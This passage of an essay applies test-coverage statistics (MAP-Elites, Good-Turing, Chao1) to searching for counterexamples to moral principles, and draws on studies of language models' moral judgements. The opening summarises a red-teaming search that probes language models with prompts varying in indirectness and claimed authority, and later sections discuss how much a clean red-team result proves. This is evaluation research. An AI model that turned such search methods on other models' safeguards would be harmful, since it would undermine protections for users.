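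*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applied MAP-Elites to the safety of language models. The grid has 625 cells, with 25 intervals for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and 25 for how much authority it claims. One language model places each prompt on the grid, and two others score from 0 to 1 how far the response departs from safe behaviour. The search had a budget of 15,000 queries for each of the three models tested.

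| Model tested | Cells filled | Cells with a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.04% | 370 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.32% | 146 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.32% | 0 |

Random prompts with the same budget filled only 5.28% of the cells for Llama-3-8B. Finding no score above 0.5 for GPT-5-Mini is more informative when the search has filled 72% of the grid than it would be at 5%.

A rival search method filled 63.20% of the same grid, so at least some of the cells left empty in the 36% result for GPT-OSS-20B could be filled. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-dimensional grid loses information. Their scoring covers ten categories of harm, including fraud and privacy violations, but the category isn't a dimension of the grid. A cell filled by a prompt about fraud may therefore provide no information about privacy violations.

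### One word apart

A grid still needs dimensions. Embeddings promise to do without them, but only if cases that are close as texts are also close morally. Consider these two cases:

- After reading about the risks, Ana consented, and the surgeon removed her kidney to save her brother.
- After reading about the risks, Ana objected, and the surgeon removed her kidney to save her brother.

They differ by one word, yet the first operation is permissible and the second is a serious wrong. Now compare a pair about promises:

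- Maya stays in bed on Friday because Tom has texted that his sister will drive him to the airport.
- A quarry in Norway never ships forty tonnes of gravel to a builder in Rotterdam, who cancelled the order by letter a week earlier.

These two cases share hardly any words, but in both someone fails to do what they promised because the promisee has released them. A search that measured distance by wording would probably count the kidney operations as near-duplicates and the gravel case as new.

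Published examples show the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in whether they use "may" or "may very well". Their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, even though the sentences now contradict each other. A searcher who discarded everything within 0.4 of a case she already had would lose one of them.

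One moral example in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changes a single letter, so that cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" becomes doing it "to shave him". Another changes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves to one who pays them off before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

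Embeddings reflect meaning as well as wording. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) separated the two in a balanced design, and reversing a text's meaning moved its embedding more than restating it faithfully did in 29 of 36 comparisons. In an initial test, the reversal had moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons, but those reversals changed only a word or two, while the restatements used almost entirely new words. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), too, negation confused embedding models in only about 29% of cases.

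Embeddings respond to both meaning and wording, and a large change in wording can outweigh a small but crucial change in meaning. This matters for moral cases because philosophers such as Foot search for counterexamples by making small changes to earlier cases. The cases most likely to refute a principle are therefore often so close to earlier ones in textual distance that they count as repeats.

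### Rewording a case and changing its facts

Two studies from 2026 distinguish changes in wording from changes in what matters morally. Both measure language models' judgements rather than embeddings directly, but they show how such a test can work.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice between two actions. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a leak, but has instructions to wait for legal review. They wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same facts. They also varied one morally relevant quantity, such as the harm the leak would do, over five levels. Every model faced each of the resulting 25 versions of a scenario 100 times. Further versions added facts that settled the dilemma, such as a manager's permission to intervene.

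Changing the wording while keeping the facts fixed shifted how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a shift of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. The models also responded to relevant changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade to a confused elderly customer in 96% of runs when it cost very little, and in 2% when it cost half her monthly pension. Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, as Libert and colleagues stress, but they are enough to show that a verdict on one wording may not hold for another.

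Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged who was at fault in the original and in 11 altered versions:

| Change to the dilemma | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
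| Cues meant to persuade, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

The models' verdicts changed in about 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same text repeatedly, so the small edits had no clear effect. Changing the point of view did have a clear effect, even though two reviewers who checked 100 altered dilemmas agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. The effect of the persuasive cues is harder to interpret because some of them add evidence. For example, a harsher verdict may be reasonable if the narrator admits to having reacted this way before.

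Verdicts in which a model had originally blamed nobody were the least stable, and 54% of them changed. Researchers should test a counterexample that depends on such a verdict in several wordings before using it to revise a principle.

Libert and colleagues' design could also test embeddings. A researcher could embed all 25 versions of the leak and check whether two wordings of the same leak lie closer together than two similarly worded leaks of different severity. If not, the covering radius mostly measures variety of style.

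Researchers already use embeddings to check that a rewrite has kept its meaning. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.90 between dilemmas and their neutrally worded versions, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. These scores show that the rewrites stayed on topic, but they can't show that the rewrites kept every morally relevant fact, since two contradictory sentences about research grants scored 0.98.

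### Embedding the features instead of the story

One fix is to change the embedding model. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) proposes an add-on that makes existing embeddings more sensitive to negation. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), however, found that models trained to notice changes in how a sentence's parts combine became worse at general text search. It also points out that a single embedding has to represent everything about a sentence as one direction, including who did what to whom and what a "not" applies to.

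A searcher could instead keep the same embedding model and change its input. She could ask a language model to list the morally relevant features of each case, then embed the list instead of the story. For both Maya's case and the quarry case, the list might be "broke a promise; the promisee had cancelled it; no harm to anyone". The lists would leave out the airport and the gravel, so the two cases would end up close together.

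Lists of a case's morally relevant features stay fairly stable when irrelevant material changes. The best evidence comes from Kilov and colleagues, who had eight models list these features for 1,000 short cases, and then again with distractions added, such as an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat. The researchers matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities. The averages for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

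A searcher also needs the lists to move apart when a relevant fact changes, which the experiment didn't test. A list containing only "the patient's consent" would fit Ana's case whether she consented or objected. Kilov and colleagues warn that a model giving the same generic answer every time would get a perfect score for stability. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, and the researchers concede that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral difference behind those changes. It did detect large failures in a much weaker model, which scored close to the level of unrelated cases under several conditions.

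The searcher can reduce the problem by asking for facts in a fixed form, such as "Ana did not consent", and by using embeddings only to make a shortlist. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes such a procedure for comparing criteria written by people and models for judging answers to moral dilemmas. The researchers first gave all the criteria the same opening words to reduce the effect of style, but kept words such as "not". They then used embeddings to find similar pairs and a language model to judge which pairs matched.

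A counterexample search would shortlist pairs of cases with similar embeddings, and the judge would decide whether the cases in each pair differ in any morally relevant way. Ten thousand cases form about 50 million pairs, so a shortlist saves a lot of work. The judge should easily see that Ana's consent matters, and the search would keep both operations. But if the searcher had embedded the original stories, Maya and the gravel would never appear on the shortlist together, and the search would still count them as two different kinds of case.

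## Estimating the kinds of case not yet seen

A judge who can tell when two cases differ in a morally relevant way can sort the cases from a search into *kinds*, or classes of morally similar cases. The searcher then knows how many kinds she has found and how often each one turned up, but not how many she has missed. Ecologists surveying a forest have the same problem, and they partly solve it by using the number of species they have caught only once or twice to roughly estimate how many they haven't caught.

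### Testing as the discovery of species

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed that software testers borrow these methods. Just as each insect in an ecologist's trap belongs to a species, each input from a fuzzer takes some path through the program. If paths are treated as species, decades of ecological statistics become available to testers. The same translation works for moral cases:

| Ecology | Software testing | Counterexample search |
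|---|---|---|
| insect | test input | case |
| species | path through the program | kind |
| trap | fuzzer | generator |
| all the insects the trap could catch | all the inputs the fuzzer could generate | all the cases the generator could produce |

Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already discovered contain nearly all the information about undiscovered species. If a searcher has already seen 299 cases of a missed lunch, one more gives her almost no information about the kinds of case she hasn't seen. But if she has seen 40 kinds only once each, she could easily have missed any one of them, and she has probably missed others like them.

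### The chance that the next case is new

The oldest of these methods comes from codebreaking. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes how Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence an officer picked from a book, and officers picked some sequences much more often than others. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a sequence the codebreakers had already seen. Good published the method in 1953.

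The *Good-Turing estimate* of the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next case belongs to a kind not yet seen, is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why it works, take one case at random out of the $n$. Its kind is missing from the remaining cases only if it was the sole example of that kind, and the chance of picking such a case is $f_1/n$. If the generator draws its cases independently, the removed case is no different from a fresh one. So $f_1/n$ is also a fair estimate of how often a fresh case would be new to a search of $n-1$ cases.

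The Fuzzing Book checks the estimate with a simulation. After 2,000 messages, 802 sequences had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a sequence that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 cases for the promise principle and a judge sorts them into 180 kinds. Forty of these kinds appear once and ten appear twice. The discovery probability is about 40/1,000, or 4%. The *sample coverage* is the share of this generator's cases that belong to kinds the searcher has already seen. It is one minus the discovery probability, or about 96%.

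This estimate is fairly reliable. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below $1/n$, so with 1,000 cases the typical error is at most about three percentage points. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes the method as a standard tool and reports a guarantee that it performs nearly as well as an "oracle" with prior information about the true probabilities. The method is worse than simple counting for common items, but that doesn't matter when estimating unseen kinds.

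### How many kinds are missing

A sample coverage of 96% makes the search sound nearly finished. To estimate how many kinds the generator could produce in total, ecologists often use *Chao1*, named after the statistician Anne Chao:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{total}} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of kinds seen and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If $f_2$ is zero, the added term becomes $f_1(f_1-1)/2$. For the 1,000 promise cases, the formula gives $180 + 40^2/20 = 260$. The searcher has found 180 of an estimated 260 kinds, or about 69%.

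The 96% and the 69% are both right because the first is a share of cases and the second is a share of kinds. The 80 missing kinds together make up about 4% of the cases the generator writes, so each appears about once in 2,000 cases. A search of 1,000 cases will miss most kinds this rare.

The counts in the example are what we would expect if the generator had 132 rare kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. In 1,000 cases, we would expect to miss about 80 of them, see 40 once, see 10 twice, and see one or two more often.

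Chao1 assumes that the rare kinds are about equally rare, as they are here. If they aren't, it tends to give too low a total. The reason is an inequality. Let $p_i$ be the probability of kind $i$, and let $f_0$ be the number of kinds the search misses. The expected counts are

$$E[f_0] = \sum_i (1-p_i)^n, \qquad E[f_1] = n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad E[f_2] = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}$$

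The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies

$$E[f_0] \;\geq\; \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2\,E[f_2]}$$

and the factor $(n-1)/n$ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound on the number of kinds, apart from random variation in the counts.

The true number of kinds can be far higher than the estimate of 260. Suppose the generator also has 1,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. In 1,000 cases, about ten of them would appear once and almost certainly none would appear twice. If ten of the 40 kinds seen once were these rare kinds, the true total would be about 1,215, and the search would have found 15% of the kinds instead of 69%. The discovery probability would still be about 4%. A searcher should therefore report the discovery probability as an estimate, but the number of kinds as "at least 260" and the share found as "at most about 69%".

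Böhme followed both figures while fuzzing a library that reads image files:

| Time | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Discovery probability | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 95 | 42 | 8 in ten million | 97.9% |

The estimates of the total number of paths varied more than the percentages suggest. The estimate was about 6,370 from the 12-hour counts and about 5,200 from the 24-hour counts. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

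The estimated share can also fall as a search continues. On a program that reads XML files, Böhme's fuzzer had found an average of 6,672 paths after 48 hours, an estimated 67% of the total. After 100 hours it had found 7,656, but the estimated share had fallen to 66%, because the search found new rare paths as fast as it finished with old ones. Runs that continued to 800 hours found about 10,800 paths.

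The same counts can help a searcher decide whether to continue. With a forecasting formula that Böhme takes from ecology, another 1,000 promise cases would be expected to add about 31 new kinds. Reaching 90% of the estimated 260 kinds would take about 2,250 more cases. The forecast for 1,000 cases is more reliable, because ecologists usually avoid forecasting beyond a doubling of the sample.

Labelling mistakes matter most among the kinds seen once. Suppose ten of those 40 are kinds already seen that the judge failed to recognise. Correcting the labels leaves 170 kinds, with 30 seen once. The discovery probability falls to 3%, the estimated total falls to 215, and the share found rises from 69% to 79%. Such mistakes are easy to make. Böhme cites a study in which even experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. A searcher who can't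 recheck all 1,000 labels every time can still recheck the 40 for kinds seen once.

These estimates don't work for a search that avoids repeats on purpose. In a covering array, for example, nearly every case may be the only one of its kind. The Good-Turing estimate would then be close to 100%, no matter how much the search had left to find. For this reason, Böhme excludes software testing tools that take a different path with every test. To estimate what is missing, a searcher needs cases from a generator that was allowed to produce repeats.

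### Several new features in one case

So far each case has belonged to a single kind. A searcher might prefer to count features, and one case can have many. Suppose that after 999 cases about lunches and lifts, the generator writes the case of Daniel and the robber. This case introduces a gun, a threat, a stranger as the promisee, and a promisee who is committing a crime. Those four features have each been seen once, but they all came from one case, so counting them separately exaggerates how often a new case contains a new feature.

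Lee and Böhme found that this exaggeration can be extreme in software. In their illustration, a program has one region that tests visit often and another, with long paths through it, that they rarely reach. After 99 tests, four parts of the program have run exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0.04. The 100th test enters the rare region, and the number of parts that have run exactly once rises to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, which is an estimate of the expected number of new parts in the next test, not a probability, since it exceeds 1.

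Their solution is to count tests instead of parts. If $Y$ is the number of tests that include at least one part seen nowhere else, the *dependency-aware* estimate is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{Y}{n}$$

In the illustration, $Y$ rises only from 2 to 3, so the estimate goes from 0.02 to 0.03. Parts of a program that always run together count once, and the estimate cannot exceed 1. The idea comes from statisticians studying classical Chinese poems, in which several rare characters can appear in the same line. For moral cases, the searcher would count the cases that contain at least one feature found in no other case. Daniel's case would then add one to the count instead of four.

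Lee and Böhme compared the two estimates on eight real programs. They ran each fuzzing campaign 20 times and checked the estimates against how often later tests reached something new. The dependency-aware estimate had one-fifth the median error of Good-Turing.

The difference matters most for deciding when to stop. In tests of the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The dependency-aware estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the Good-Turing estimate after almost 6 hours. Across the programs, the error in stopping time was about one-seventh as large with the dependency-aware estimate. But for a library that handles PNG images the errors were nearly equal, and for one that captures network traffic both estimates led to stopping hours too late.

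The gain for moral cases will probably be smaller than for SQLite. One run of a program can visit hundreds of parts that depend on one another, whereas a short moral case might have a dozen labelled features. But moral features also come in clusters. Cases with guns tend to involve threats, and cases in hospitals tend to involve doctors, patients and consent, so counting cases is still the safer choice.

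The discovery probability also includes new cases that are not faults. When Lee and Böhme tested four programs with known bugs, even their better estimate was on average roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the chance of finding a new bug, because most new behaviour is harmless. Most new kinds of broken promise will likewise fit the principle, so the chance of meeting a new counterexample is probably much lower than the 4% chance of meeting something new in the example.

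### A search that changes its own sampling

The estimates assume that the probability of finding each kind of case stays the same throughout the search. Many of the better searches deliberately break this assumption. A coverage-guided fuzzer builds on its discoveries, which makes similar ones more likely. A language model that works from its own earlier cases does the same. After writing a case about a promise made under threat, it may write others about blackmail, threats against a relative, and threats by someone other than the promisee.

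Böhme calls this *adaptive sampling bias*. It can make estimates misleading, as it did for the image library. After nearly six hours, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then the fuzzer suddenly found many more, and the estimated share of paths found dropped sharply. Böhme compares such cases to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. The counts from the other forests would not reveal that those species were missing.

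The bias shrinks over time, because the search changes less as new discoveries become rarer. Correcting for it earlier is difficult. Lee and Böhme tested three estimates designed for adaptive fuzzers. One, which uses only the data since the last useful discovery, was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, which would make a tester far too confident. The other two were too high, which is the safer error, by an average factor of about 30 for the dependency-aware version and about 70 for the other.

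With errors that large, it makes more sense to look for counterexamples and estimate what is missing separately. The searcher can use an adaptive search for the first and a fixed generator for the second. The generator gets the same instructions every time and has no memory of earlier cases.

She also has to be careful about checking the estimate too often. If she checks it after every batch and stops the first time it falls below 1%, she will tend to stop when it happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for developers deciding when to release an AI system they are testing. It gives an upper bound on the chance of an unseen type of failure that holds at every point in the test simultaneously, so a developer can check it as often as they like and stop at any time.

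The method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each test that the chance of a new type of failure is below some level, say 1%. If the chance is 1% or more, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 1%. Since the chance falls as testing goes on, Li and colleagues split the dollar among many gamblers who start at different times, so that early losses don't ruin them all. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking.

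They also let the developer define a failure as "unseen" if none of the fixes made so far would deal with it, which suits moral principles well. After someone adds "or by threats" to the promise principle, a case of blackmail is no longer new, because the amended principle handles it, but a promise made by a sleepwalker would still be new. The bound would then apply to the chance of a counterexample that calls for another amendment, which is closer to what a moral philosopher wants to know than the chance of a new kind of case.

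### How finely to divide the kinds

Like the coverage scores, these estimates depend on how finely the labels divide the cases. Here are three ways of sorting the same 1,000 promise cases, with made-up counts for the first and last:

| Labels | Kinds found | Seen once | Seen twice | Discovery probability | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, such as "broken appointment" | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 12 | 100% |
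| Medium, as in the example so far | 180 | 40 | 10 | 4% | 260 | 69% |
| Fine, including the place and the time of day | 950 | 910 | 35 | 91% | 12,780 | 7% |

With still finer labels, every case would be its own kind and the discovery probability would be 100%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which sorts language models' answers by meaning, notes that a Good-Turing-based estimate of the total number of kinds is undefined in that situation.

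In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect with data from motion sensors worn by two people. They divided the recordings into 1,533 short windows and sorted these in three ways. Sorting by activity alone, such as walking, gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and then adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. They measured the *blind-spot mass*, the total probability of all states with fewer examples than some minimum number. It rose with each finer division, although the data were the same.

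They also argue that merging kinds of case can understate the gap but never overstate it. Suppose a searcher merges "threat of violence" and "blackmail" into the single kind "threat". One case of blackmail then covers the merged kind, even if no case includes a threat of violence. If no case includes either sort of threat, both of the original kinds are unseen too. Merging can therefore make an unseen kind count as seen, but not the reverse, so the probability of the unseen kinds can only fall or stay the same. The same is true of the Good-Turing estimate, because a merged kind seen once must contain an original kind seen once.

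This makes a coarse estimate a lower bound, but only if the finer distinctions matter morally. The 91% in the table mostly reflects differences in place and time of day, so a searcher who tried to reduce it would spend her effort on cases that differ only in these details, such as lunches in different restaurants.

Pal and colleagues report that with very fine states, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples, and that hospital records gave the same figure. They take this as evidence of a general pattern, but the hospital sample had only 275 admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and finer or coarser codes would have raised or lowered the figure. They also estimated each state's probability from its share of the data, which gave zero probability to states that never appeared. Their curves therefore show how thinly the data cover the states they contain, but estimating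 the probability of unseen states still requires Good-Turing.

A reasonable approach is to fix the labels before generating any moral cases, and to separate two kinds only when the difference could plausibly change a verdict. The searcher can then report the estimate at two levels of detail, for example a discovery probability of 1% with 30 kinds and 4% with 180, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the labels.

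### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a search has found no counterexample at all. How much that means depends first on how rare a counterexample the search could have been expected to find. If counterexamples make up 1 in 100 of the generator's cases, the chance that $n$ independent cases include none is $0.99^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, we need

$$0.99^n \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

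which means 299 cases. For counterexamples that occur once in 1,000 cases, the number is 2,995, and for once in 10,000 it is 29,956. A handy approximation is three divided by the rate.

The calculation assumes that the judge recognises every counterexample. If they miss half of them, the effective rate is 1 in 200 and the searcher needs 598 cases instead of 299.

It also assumes that the cases are independent, but cases from a language model often aren't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the same problem in safety tests that use many variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases from the same template. Suppose the 1,000 promise cases came from 40 templates with 25 variations each, and the correlation is 0.1.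 Dividing by 3.4 leaves the equivalent of about 294 independent cases, slightly too few for the 95% standard. Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate, but dependence always makes a clean record less surprising, and so less informative.

Even 299 independent clean cases don't make it 95% likely that the principle is sound. That also depends on how plausible the principle was beforehand, and on how well the search tells good principles from bad ones. Kaur gives a formula for the second part. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one run of a test reports a fault if there is a serious one, and $q_0$ the chance that it reports a fault if there isn't. After $n$ independent runs without a reported fault, the odds that there is a serious fault change by the factor

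$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

A factor of 1 means that the clean record is worth nothing. Starting from even odds that a principle has a serious flaw, one clean run of three different searches would have these effects:

| Search | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Odds of a flaw after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually finds real flaws and seldom reports false ones | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 to 9 |
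| Reports flaws in almost every principle | 0.9 | 0.85 | 2 to 3 |
| Never produces the relevant kind of case | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

The first two searches are equally good at finding flaws, but when the first reports no counterexamples, that is much stronger evidence that the principle is sound. The second search reports counterexamples to nearly every principle, so it rarely reports none, whether or not the principle is sound. A language model that accepts too many invalid counterexamples would have this weakness.

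The last row describes the 10,000 missed lunches if the flaw concerns threats. The search had no chance of finding the flaw, so the factor is 1 to the power of 10,000, which is 1. The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is also uninformative: it is zero, because all the lunches belong to one kind and no kind appears exactly once. Lee and Böhme avoid such zeros by counting at least one rare item, which would give an equally uninformative 1 in 10,000.

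The same formula applies when a search consists of single cases. If a flawed principle would fail in 1% of them and a sound one in none, finding no counterexample in 299 cases multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 0.05. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance of a flaw at about 5%. Someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a flaw, perhaps because most simple moral principles have turned out to have exceptions, should still put it at 31%.

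Kaur's *evidential ceiling* is the most that a single result can shift these odds within a given budget. The ceiling is low for very rare faults. Suppose a tester can run 100,000 prompts and wants to know whether a harm occurs at some rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result can't halve the odds. For faults this rare, a more discriminating search helps more than a longer one. One clean run of the first search in the table provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test of whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that.

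A run of an adaptive search counts as a single trial, however many cases it contains. An expert who asks a hundred questions, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A chain in which a language model alternately attacks and repairs a definition for 50 rounds should also count as one. A second trial has to start over without using anything from the first.

To use the formula, a searcher needs to know $q_1$. Kaur recommends measuring it with a *positive control*, which in AI safety is a model known to have the dangerous ability. For a moral principle, the searcher can plant a flaw. For example, she can delete the release exception from the promise principle, run the search on the damaged version, and see whether it finds a case like the one where Tom texts Maya that he no longer needs a lift. If 18 of 20 fresh runs find one, $q_1$ is about 0.9 for that flaw. She can get a rough idea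 of $q_0$ by running the search on a principle she has good reason to trust.

Planted flaws probably make the search look better than it is. Somebody had to think of each one, and a language model's training data probably includes many discussions of the familiar exceptions to promises. If the model finds that a release exception is missing, that is only weak evidence that it would find an exception no philosopher has written about.

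### The limits of the generator

Every figure in these calculations describes what one generator produces under one set of instructions. Böhme notes that a fuzzer's statistics hold only for inputs it can generate, and compares the fuzzer to a light trap, which may not attract insects that are insensitive to light. A larger catch from the same trap improves the estimate only for insects that do come to light.

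Using several sources widens the range an estimate covers but does not make it complete. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used Chao1 to estimate how many useful instructions for a language model they had yet to find. They collected instructions from the web, a language model's suggestions and an automatic search for better prompts. They still describe their result as an estimate of what "this sampling process has not yet drawn", not of what no process could find.

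Kaur shows that, without some further assumption, a clean record places no limit on the failure rate in a different mixture of cases, because the failures could all be among cases that are very rare in the test but very common in the other mixture.

Suppose the company that made the language model in the example had trained it to avoid violence, so that none of its 1,000 promise cases could have involved a weapon. The discovery probability would still be 4% and the estimated total 260, because both are calculated from the kinds of case the model does produce. If the searcher then switched to a model without that restriction, far more than 4% of its cases might be new, perhaps including one about a man who promises fifty dollars to a robber.

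## Which cases should count, and how much

Statistical estimates of what a search has missed weight each kind of case by how often the generator produces it. But how often a language model produces a kind of case doesn't determine how much it matters morally. If an update makes the model write about lunches twice as often, lunches don't become more important. Measuring the share of moral cases covered requires weights from another source, because the share is undefined without them.

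### One search with three scores

Giving every cell the same weight is still a choice about how much each case counts. Suppose a searcher lists four yes/no dimensions of a broken promise: release, serious harm, deception and pressure on the promiser. These make 16 cells. Her 500 cases cover all eight cells without pressure and none of the eight with it, so equal weighting gives her a score of 50%.

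A colleague finds "pressure" too crude and divides it into nine kinds, from nagging to a threat with a gun. With "no pressure" included, the dimension now has ten values, which makes 80 cells. The same 500 cases still cover eight of them, so the score is 10%.

Another colleague keeps promises made under pressure as one category and divides those made without pressure into nine, such as volunteering, agreeing to a request, swearing an oath or signing a contract. The 500 cases happen to include all nine in every combination with the other dimensions, so the score is 90%.

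| Values of the fourth dimension | Cells | Cells covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no pressure; pressure | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| no pressure; nine sorts of pressure | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| nine sorts of unpressured promise; pressure | 80 | 72 | 90% |

Dividing a value into nine parts gives it nine times the weight of a value left whole. The *principle of indifference* in probability theory has the same problem. Under this principle, we treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them, so the probabilities depend on how we divide the possibilities.

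The searcher can make her score independent of how she divides the cases. If she gives promises under pressure half the total weight and all others the other half, then splits each half among however many parts it has, all three divisions give 50%. But she has to choose those weights herself, because the list of dimensions doesn't determine them.

### How often cases arise

A researcher searching for counterexamples could weight each kind of case by how often people meet it. A coverage score of 95% would then mean that 95% of the cases people meet belong to kinds she has tested. She would need data on how often each kind arises in everyday life.

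The largest study of this sort is *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, by Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025). They analysed 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Three of the researchers read about 400 posts to draw up a list of dilemma types, then refined it on another 100, ending with 29 types. More than 1,200 people labelled 5,090 posts, each of which could have several types, and a program trained on their labels then classified the rest.

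The most common type, found in 44.2% of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Overreacting came up in 35.7%, failing to do what someone in a relationship expects in 24.0%, unintended harm in 22.9% and rudeness in 21.2%. Broken promises appeared in 9.0%, or about 33,000 posts.

These 33,000 posts are the ones that matter for the promise principle, and the list does not divide "broken promise" into smaller types. A post can have several types, so a searcher could count how many of these posts also involve lying. To learn how many involve a release or a threat, she would have to sort the posts again.

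The forum probably contains few releases from promises, however common they are in life, because it collects cases that worried somebody enough to write about them. If Tom texts Maya that he no longer needs a lift, she has no reason to ask strangers whether she must still drive him. The forum also leaves out much at the other extreme. Yudkin and colleagues say their approach does not give a full account of severe violations, or of the bizarre cases that test the limits of our intuitions.

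Reddit's users are also young, with 44% of them aged 18 to 29. To check whether this mattered, the researchers asked 510 people, chosen to match the US census, to describe an experience that made them worry they were in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types in the two samples correlated at 0.73. Unintended harm was the most common type in the second sample, and more than 10% of the experiences involved a broken promise. The pattern therefore extends beyond one forum, but it may not hold outside the United States. Yudkin and colleagues expect collectivist societies to report even more dilemmas about relationships, but nobody has tested this with their list.

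Another way to collect cases is to interrupt people at random moments. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, people reported whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9% mentioned such an act.

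Care or harm accounted for 50.6% of the acts, fairness for 13.9% and honesty for 12.8%. Authority, sanctity, loyalty, self-discipline and liberty each accounted for between 3% and 6%. This method records small kindnesses that nobody would post on a forum, but it misses most of what happens at night because Hofmann and colleagues signalled people only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. They also counted acts that people had only heard about, and people were more than twice as likely to hear about an immoral act as a moral one, so the study's frequencies partly reflect gossip and news.

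The two studies can't easily be combined. Hofmann and colleagues sorted acts mainly by the moral foundations, which have no category for promises. When Yudkin and colleagues compared their types with the foundations, several, such as failing to do what someone expects, had almost no correlation with any foundation. The forum's posts can also be sorted by subject instead of type of dilemma, as *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* does. Weddings make up 4.2% of the posts in Yudkin and colleagues' map of situations. A search that included no weddings would miss that 4.2% if coverage were measured by subject, but might miss nothing if it were measured by the 29 types. Frequency data can supply the weights, but someone still has to choose how to classify the cases.

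### What is at stake

Rare cases can matter more than common ones, because a wrong verdict about a sick baby may lead to the baby's death, while a wrong verdict about a missed lunch leaves a friend eating alone. A searcher could therefore weight each kind of case by the harm of acting on a wrong verdict, or by that harm multiplied by how often such cases arise.

The following numbers are made up, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

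| Kind of broken promise | Number per 1,000 | Cost of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain breach | 700 | 1 |
| Release | 200 | 1 |
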